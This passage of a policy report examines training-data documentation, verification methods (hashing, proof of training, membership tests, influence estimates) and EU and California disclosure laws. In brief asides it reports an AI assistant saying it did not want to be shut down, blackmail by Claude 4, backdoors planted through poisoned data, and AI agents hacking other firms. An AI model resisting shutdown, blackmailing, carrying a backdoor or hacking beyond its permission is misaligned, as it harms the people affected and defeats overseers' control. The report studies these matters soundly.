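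The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, checks records that other people have written. In 2023 its volunteers traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, back to their original sources. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for about 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. A follow-up in 2024 covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, yet over 80% of the source material in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Evidently, people who repackaged the data had not passed the restrictions on.

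A licence is a short fact that someone can look up, but hosting sites often get it wrong. Their records of something as debatable as a text's moral outlook would probably be less accurate still.

### Where moral content could go

| Form | Existing field | What a curator could write there |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whether a sample represents the larger set | Which religions, regions or periods the sample favours |
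| Data statement | Curation rationale | Why the curator chose these texts, and what views the filters removed |
| Data statement | Who wrote or spoke the text | Whose moral judgements the corpus contains |
| Data card | Unsuitable uses | Questions on which the text would teach bad or outdated advice |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Generation method | The model and instructions behind synthetic documents, which matter because of subliminal learning |
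| Croissant | Free-text description | A short summary of any of these |

An entry that used these fields might look like this. The corpus and all its figures are invented.

| Midland Advice Columns, version 1.2 | |
|---|---|
| Origin | Readers' letters and columnists' replies from four regional newspapers in England. The publisher scanned its own archive and licensed the text for training. |
| Period | 1958 to 1994. The 1970s supply 61% of the columns. |
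| Authors | Five columnists, four of them women, all born before 1940. The letter writers are unknown, and the newspapers may have edited or made up some letters. |
| Purpose | To add everyday moral advice to a midtraining corpus. |
| Views over-represented | Two readers went through 400 columns chosen at random. Of the 92 about unhappy marriages, 63 advised staying, 11 advised leaving, and 18 gave no clear advice or divided the readers. |
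| Filters applied | The curators started with 46,000 columns. They removed 3,100 duplicates, 1,900 unreadable scans and 820 columns that a toxicity classifier flagged, which left 40,180. |
| What the toxicity filter removed | The curators read 100 of the 820 columns. Domestic violence was the subject of 58, and in 35 of those the columnist told the writer to leave. Only four of the 100 contained abuse. |
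| Unsuitable uses | Advising people at risk of violence, or representing British opinion today. |

The row on what the toxicity filter removed affects how to interpret the row on over-represented views. If the samples are typical, about 1,100 of the remaining columns advise someone to leave a marriage, and the filter removed nearly 290 more. The corpus leans towards advising people to stay partly because of what the columnists believed, and partly because the filter misclassified letters about violence as abusive. Readers could not have learned this from an entry that only read "filtered for toxicity".

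Reading 500 columns takes a few days. Nobody can read every source in a web crawl, so a curator would have to rely on classifiers for most of it and accept errors like those Ceron and colleagues found in political labels. The full process makes most sense for text that a developer chooses or writes specifically to influence a model's values.

### How much do developers disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The questions were stricter than before and 55 were new, so the drop exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. But companies did cooperate less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

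Training data was one of the subjects on which the companies scored lowest. They averaged 31% on how they acquire data and 15% on the data itself, which covers its size, languages, subject matter and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the data itself.

| Company | How it acquires data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
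| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from talking about their data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since IBM answered every question. The scores predate California's disclosure law, AB 2013, and came only months after the EU published its summary template, so some companies might score higher now. Even a perfect score would reveal little about moral content, because the index covers the data's languages and subject areas but not the views expressed in it.

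Openly released models are not much better documented. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose developers publish such accounts, are still unusual.

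Smaller developers mostly describe their work in model cards, the pages that accompany models on sites such as Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, and the median card was about 238 words long. An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% named their training datasets and 18% mentioned bias.

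In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to turn public information about 97,940 models into standard inventories. The software always filled in the basic structure, but the fields for limitations and responsible use were often blank.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar problem with datasets, whose creators were best at describing what the data is for and worst at describing how they had collected and processed it. Most moral selection happens during collection and processing, as the advice columns illustrate.

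All of these studies count a field as complete if someone has filled it in, whether or not the answer is true. Gebru and colleagues say plainly that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Proof needs other methods:

| Method | What it tests | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Whether a file is the one the developer committed to | The file and a published code |
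| Proof of training data | Whether the declared data produced the model | The corpus, the training code, saved copies of the model and suitable hardware |
| Membership test | Whether a particular text was in the corpus | The text and usually the probabilities the model gives to each token |
| Output tracing | Whether an answer repeats training text | The answer and a searchable copy of the corpus |
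| Influence estimate | Which documents made an answer more likely | The corpus and the model's parameters |

### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. No one knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A developer can use this to fix the contents of a corpus without publishing it:

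1. Compute the hash of every document.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. Repeat with the results until one code is left.
3. Publish that code, with the date, before training starts.
4. When an auditor asks about a document, supply it along with the other hashes needed to recompute the final code.

The last step requires very little data because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. A corpus of a billion documents needs 30 rounds, so the auditor needs only 30 hashes to confirm that one advice column is in it. If the developer sorts the document hashes first, it can also show that a document is absent by revealing the two adjacent hashes that the document's hash would fall between. This only rules out an exact copy, because changing one comma in the column would change its hash.

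Committing to a corpus with a hash takes little compute and is reliable today. Croissant already has an optional field for each file's SHA-256 hash. But a developer can commit to one corpus and train on another, even by accident. A hash of the intended corpus would not have revealed the data missing from the failed Apertus run.

Some newer tools are designed to connect the commitment to the training run. Erfan and colleagues list several, including AIBoMGen, which signs a record of dataset hashes during training, and AICert, which uses hardware security features to tie those hashes to the finished model. Anyone checking the claim has to trust the tool and the hardware maker as well as the developer.

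### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to test whether a developer really trained on the declared corpus. The developer must prepare for the test before training:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed, a number that controls the random choices in training.
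2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing any document would therefore reshuffle the whole corpus.
3. The developer trains the model and saves copies of it, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
4. An auditor receives the corpus, the code and the checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and confirms the starting point and the order.
5. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint remembers the documents that supposedly came just before it.
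6. The auditor retrains a few stretches between checkpoints, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and compares the results with the developer's.

The memory test relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the checkpoint right after d's turn and then slowly decline. If it jumps anywhere else, or nowhere, the developer's account is wrong. Checking 1% of the documents this way, together with the hashing, costs about 1.3% as much as the original training. Retraining costs extra.

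Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and ran the memory test on models with up to a billion parameters. The memory test exposed fake checkpoints and detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared text. It couldn't detect secret additions, because an auditor can't test for undisclosed documents. Retraining did detect them, even when the researchers had added computer code amounting to only 5% of one stretch of training data.

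The auditor still has to pick the right stretch to retrain. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor retrains 20 at random. If the developer added undeclared text to 200 of them, the auditor has about a 99% chance of picking at least one of those 200. If the text is in only five, the chance is about 10%. A large addition to one stretch can be detectable because it changes the model's parameters more than usual, but a small one may not be.

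Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions to the training data, such as the few hundred documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training text doesn't exist in advance. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a model's values, because post-training can override earlier training, as it did in the experiment with ships' crews.

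The auditor also needs access to the developer's most valuable secrets and hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. A trusted, isolated computer cluster could reduce the risk of leaks, but no leading commercial developer appears to have gone through such an audit. If one did, the auditor would have the real corpus and could check claims about its content by reading samples.

### Membership tests

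A newspaper that suspects a developer of training a model on its advice columns usually has only the columns and access to the model. A membership test looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest sign is an unusually low loss on that text.

Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data work poorly on large language models. In 2024 Duan and others tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public, and most barely beat guessing. A large model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, so each has little effect on it. Many texts outside the training data also closely resemble texts inside it. In 2025 Hayes and others used a method that needs far more computation, because it compares the model with many others trained for the purpose. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, their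 test correctly identified which was which less than 70% of the time under realistic conditions.

Some tests that seemed to detect whether a text was in the corpus had been detecting other differences. A test can succeed by recognising old-fashioned prose, for example, if all the texts known to be in the corpus are older than the comparison texts. Zhang and others (2024) object more broadly that a convincing test needs a known rate of false alarms. Measuring that rate would require an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which nobody outside the company has.

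Some researchers recommend planting random text in advance to test later whether a model was trained on it. A newspaper could write 1,000 random sentences, hide one in its columns and keep the other 999 secret. If a model was not trained on the columns, the published sentence would have a one in 1,000 chance of being the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The sentence usually has to appear many times to leave a detectable trace, and a developer's filters might remove it as nonsense or repetition.

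A clear positive result on a membership test can show that a text was in the training corpus, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it wasn't. For example, Llama's failure to complete most of the Russian articles that DFRLab tried didn't establish that Meta had excluded them. Membership tests therefore can't confirm a developer's claim to have filtered something out. They also don't measure how a text affected the model's behaviour.

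### Tracing answers to documents

Users can search an open corpus directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching the trillions of tokens used to train the Olmo models. The tool looks for the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the corpus, keeps the rarest, and shows the documents that contain them, most relevant first. The search takes seconds because the developers indexed the whole corpus beforehand.

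The tool is good at finding quotations and stock phrases, but it misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name broke the match into short fragments that also appeared in many other documents.

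The same problem probably applies to moral views, since a model can advise someone to stay in an unhappy marriage without repeating a sentence from any column. Even an exact match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as with the matches in *One Model, Many Morals*.

### Estimating influence

Influence methods try to measure cause. They ask how a model's answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. The usual estimate of the effect of a document z on an answer q is

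influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, and ∇L shows how the loss on a text changes as each parameter changes. The matrix H adjusts for how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the parameters. A large positive result means learning from z also makes q more likely, even if the two share no words. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 7 billion rows and as many columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

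In 2023 Grosse and others at Anthropic applied such an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, a model playing an AI assistant responded that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages mostly shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they were about survival and about AI systems with human feelings. This is some of the most direct evidence that stories about AI shape how a model describes itself. A similar analysis could test the suggestion that science fiction contributed to Claude 4's blackmail.

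However, the researchers searched only part of the training data, and influence was usually spread over many passages, so no single story accounted for the answer. The formula also estimates the effect of a tiny change near the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving out a whole kind of text. In 2024 Chang and others traced factual answers in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the most influential passages were often not the ones that stated the fact. Ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated it. It would be even harder to judge whether the method had found the right documents for a moral view, because no single passage needs to state that view.

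The most reliable check is to retrain the model without the suspect documents and see what changes. Retraining is expensive, so an auditor could use influence estimates to choose which documents to test, but only if the developer supplied the corpus.

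## What must developers disclose about their training data by law?

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary mainly has to cover where the data came from, who has rights over it and how the developer processed it. Neither law requires a developer to describe the moral views in a corpus, and the largest developers' summaries are too vague for a reader to infer much about those views. The EU also requires a confidential file, from which officials could learn a good deal more. California's law is in force, but a federal appeals court is considering a constitutional challenge to it.

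### The EU's public summary and confidential file

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright owners and others enforce their rights, and should be comprehensive but not technically detailed.

Developers have to follow a six-page form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts:

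- General information covers the developer, the model, the rough amount of text, images, audio and video, the languages, and the date of the newest data.
- The list of sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
- The part on processing covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

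The confidential file is broader than the public summary. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained and selected the data, curation methods such as cleaning and filtering, and how the developer detects unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. If asked, developers give the file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, or to national authorities. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this file unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

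The difference affects what the public and officials can learn about the removal of moral content. Suppose a toxicity filter deletes advice columns about domestic violence, as in the invented Midland dataset. The developer could publish a summary that never mentions the filter, because the form's only field on removing content concerns illegal material. The Annex XI file would have to describe the filtering method, but officials still might not learn about the lost columns, because the annex doesn't clearly require developers to examine what a filter removed.

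Both duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. For models that were on the market before that date, developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules during the first year.

### Enforcement since August 2026

That one-year grace period ended on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before the deadline.

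The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies that received them.

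The office's best-known inquiries concern the behavior of AI agents rather than training data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. On December 4, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies could expect EU investigations over the summer's incidents.

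The office is also looking into the public summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin. The office doesn't appear to have announced any fine or formal finding about a summary as of early December 2026.

### How good are the published summaries?

The Dublin researchers and a colleague at Mozilla made the first systematic check of these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). They looked for every summary published by January 12, 2026, first with search engines and chatbots, then by going through model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand.

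The researchers broke the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given both a name and a contact address. Each check scored 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions counted more. They averaged the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). One researcher did the scoring and another verified it.

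They found no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the form but was not presented as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
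| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered in its document only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. By contrast, SpeakLeash, a Polish project, used an optional comments field to explain that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative text, along with Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A curator could use the same field to describe the moral views expressed in a corpus.

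These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI got full marks for its section on crawled data, apparently because it reported using only licensed data and so had little to explain. Blankvoort and colleagues do not report checking the answers against the training data.

The large developers have since published summaries, but mostly poor ones. On August 7, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. It listed another 46 models that seemed to need one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and several versions of Gemini. The lab calls that list preliminary, and some developers may believe one summary covers a whole family of models.

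| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

In August the lab found that most developers named Common Crawl as a source without saying which snapshots they had used, and none named the websites they had crawled themselves. Some wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so it's unclear whether they did. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child abuse images.

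### One summary, field by field

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much a reader can learn about one of the most capable models. It is dated September 2, the day before the model went on sale in the EU.

| Field | OpenAI's answer | What it shows about moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and type of text | More than 10 trillion tokens of web pages, reference works, technical documents, code and other text | Very little, because it gives no shares |
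| Newest data and languages | August 6, 2026; many languages, with strong English coverage | Recent changes in moral opinion may be present, and English-speaking writers probably have a large influence |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and others that OpenAI doesn't name | Common Crawl's known imbalances may apply, depending on the filters |
| Licensed and private data | Partnerships with third parties that OpenAI doesn't name | Nothing about whose views the company paid for |
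| Crawled websites | Kinds of site, such as patent archives, government resources and community sites | Everyday moral judgement is probably included, in unknown amounts |
| User data | Conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, unless users opt out | Users' own dilemmas may be included |
| Synthetic data | Text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models that OpenAI doesn't name | Some of the models that could have passed on hidden traits |
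| Other sources | Examples of work written by professionals | Little |
| Copyright opt-outs | OpenAI's crawler obeys robots.txt | Some publishers are missing, but not which ones |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" keywords, matching against known files, and classifiers | Nothing about text that is lawful but objectionable |

The field on crawled websites should be the most informative. Developers must list the sites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained when the form came out. This means the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. OpenAI gave categories instead of names. With the names, a reader could look for Pravda sites or compare the number of news sites with the number of known misinformation sites. A list of domains would still be imprecise, because "reddit.com" covers both a forum that judges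 family quarrels and one about gardening.

The form's size ranges are also very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The form also has no field for the amount of synthetic text. If OpenAI had made 1% of its corpus synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, the share Tice and colleagues used, the summary could look the same even though those stories would total more than 100 billion tokens.

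OpenAI says it filtered data from several kinds of sources for "quality and safety", but it doesn't define either word or say how many documents it removed. The studies of quality filters showed that readers can't assume such filters preserve the balance of views.

### California's twelve topics

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. It covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and also applies to anyone who substantially modifies such a system. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies. It contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

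Each developer must post a "high-level summary" on its website. An earlier, stricter draft called for a description of each dataset, according to the law firm ECJ. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. The table compares it with the law's twelve topics.

| Topic | OpenAI's answer | What a fuller answer could show about moral content |
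|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Whose judgements the corpus contains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world | Whether some text is there to teach values |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | The relative size of each collection |
| 4. Types of data points, including any labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | The curator's own categories, such as "toxic" |
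| 5. Whether the data is protected by copyright or similar rights, or is all in the public domain | Some may be copyrighted and some is in the public domain | Roughly how much the corpus relies on old books |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It has partnerships with third parties | Which publishers had a paid influence |
| 7. Personal information | Some may be included | Whether personal testimony survived the filters |
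| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some may be included | Almost nothing |
| 9. Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | What the developer tried to remove, and why |
| 10. When the data was collected | Since about 2018, and continuing | Whether collection stopped before a change in public opinion |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | 2021 | Almost nothing |
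| 12. Use of synthetic data | Yes | Whether models wrote text to teach values, if the developer chooses to explain its purpose |

The ninth topic is the most promising, because a developer must say why it cleaned its data. An honest answer might be "to remove writing that promotes racial hatred" or "to remove stories about deceitful AI", but OpenAI's answer is so general that it would fit almost any corpus.

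OpenAI's two disclosures also give different start dates. The California summary puts the start of data collection at about 2018, while the EU summary puts the start of crawling at about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to crawls by other organisations, but neither document explains the difference.

Anthropic and xAI also published summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's as high-level and general, OpenAI's especially. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) likewise found that both stopped well short of describing particular datasets. xAI's summary names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies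 to reveal their training data?*

The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks many developers were waiting to see these early summaries from the leading companies and will probably base their own on them. If California's attorney general doesn't object, a few vague paragraphs may become the accepted way to comply.

### xAI v. Bonta

On December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. It claimed that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation, violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak, and is too vague. xAI published its own summary the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

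Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue because it had a real fear of enforcement, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims (PPC Land, 2026).

In its trade-secret claim, xAI had mostly described the industry in general and hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. On the vagueness claim, the judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty. The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding, but he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning it, which is less than an injunction requires.

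xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. A panel of judges heard the case on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. Judge Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal is only about the injunction, so xAI could lose it and still win the case later.

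### Can a state compel this speech?

American courts treat a legal duty to publish information as compelled speech. The result often depends on which of three tests they apply, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
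| Central Hudson | To commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Zauderer | To factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to the state's interest, and no undue burden |

xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California argues that the summaries are facts about a product and deserve an easier test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that accurate information about products helps people to decide as consumers and as citizens.

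Judge Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He postponed deciding whether the law requires more than necessary.

The summaries published so far give his reasoning little support. OpenAI's single statement can't help anyone choose between two OpenAI models, and it offers little help in choosing between OpenAI and a competitor. California could reply that it should therefore insist on better summaries, but demanding more detail would strengthen xAI's argument that the law goes too far.

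The ruling also suggests that a law about moral content would be harder to defend. xAI argued that AB 2013 was really aimed at bias in training data, which would make it more controversial. The judge rejected this because the language about bias came from a union federation that supported the bill, and the law requires no disclosure about bias. But California has argued on appeal that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from, which could revive xAI's argument.

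In 2024, after the company behind X sued, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked a reporting requirement in California's AB 587. The law required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content that the state had chosen, such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, points out that every report had to address these categories, so the same objection applied to all of them. A law that made developers estimate how much of a corpus is racist or irreligious would probably fail in the same way.

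A narrower law might survive, since the court suggested in the AB 587 case that a state could require companies to publish the moderation policies they already have. By analogy, a state could require developers to publish their existing filter categories and how many documents each filter removed, without asking them to judge whether a text is hateful. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise asking for facts and not making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject.

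### Are datasets trade secrets?

xAI says its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". According to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, it calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In its appeal it adds that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect. This is plausible, since developers spend heavily on choosing and mixing data, and a competitor who learned that a particular archive improved a model could go and license it. The Supreme Court has also held that trade secrets can be property. xAI has a further argument in that the law reaches back to systems released in 2022, when developers had no reason to expect it.

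California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without apparent harm, and Sokhansanj thinks this would count heavily against xAI if the state accepts those summaries as adequate. But California's defence works best if the law requires very little, and a summary vague enough to protect every trade secret also leaves out nearly everything about how the developer selected the text.

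The law can protect trade secrets by having developers give the details to officials in confidence, as the EU does with the Annex XI file, or by allowing redactions. California's SB 53, which requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, lets them redact trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that AB 2013 has no such exemption. Either approach makes the public rely on officials to notice problems, and an official looking for copyright violations or security risks may have no reason to ask whose moral views a filter removed.

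Supporters of AB 2013 also make a safety argument. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the Washington research group CAIDP, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against the misuse of AI to make weapons, and that without disclosure nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. The removal experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support the claim about protection. But AB 2013 as developers now apply it doesn't solve the disclosure problem, because OpenAI's summary doesn't show whether the company filtered out such data.

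### Federal override and other bills

Congress could end the dispute over AB 2013 by overriding state laws, but it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and calls on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November 2026.

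Some members of Congress want a national disclosure law. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on disclosing where training data comes from, how developers train their models and whether they collect user data. The TRAIN Act, which senators introduced in July 2025, concerns the use of copyrighted works.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) took a more specific approach. As introduced, it would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to tell them about its use of their works, for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses. OpenAI urged lawmakers not to impose such a duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). A newspaper with the right to ask could find out whether its advice columns are in a corpus without relying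 on unreliable membership tests, but it would not learn how many other columns are there or what they advise.
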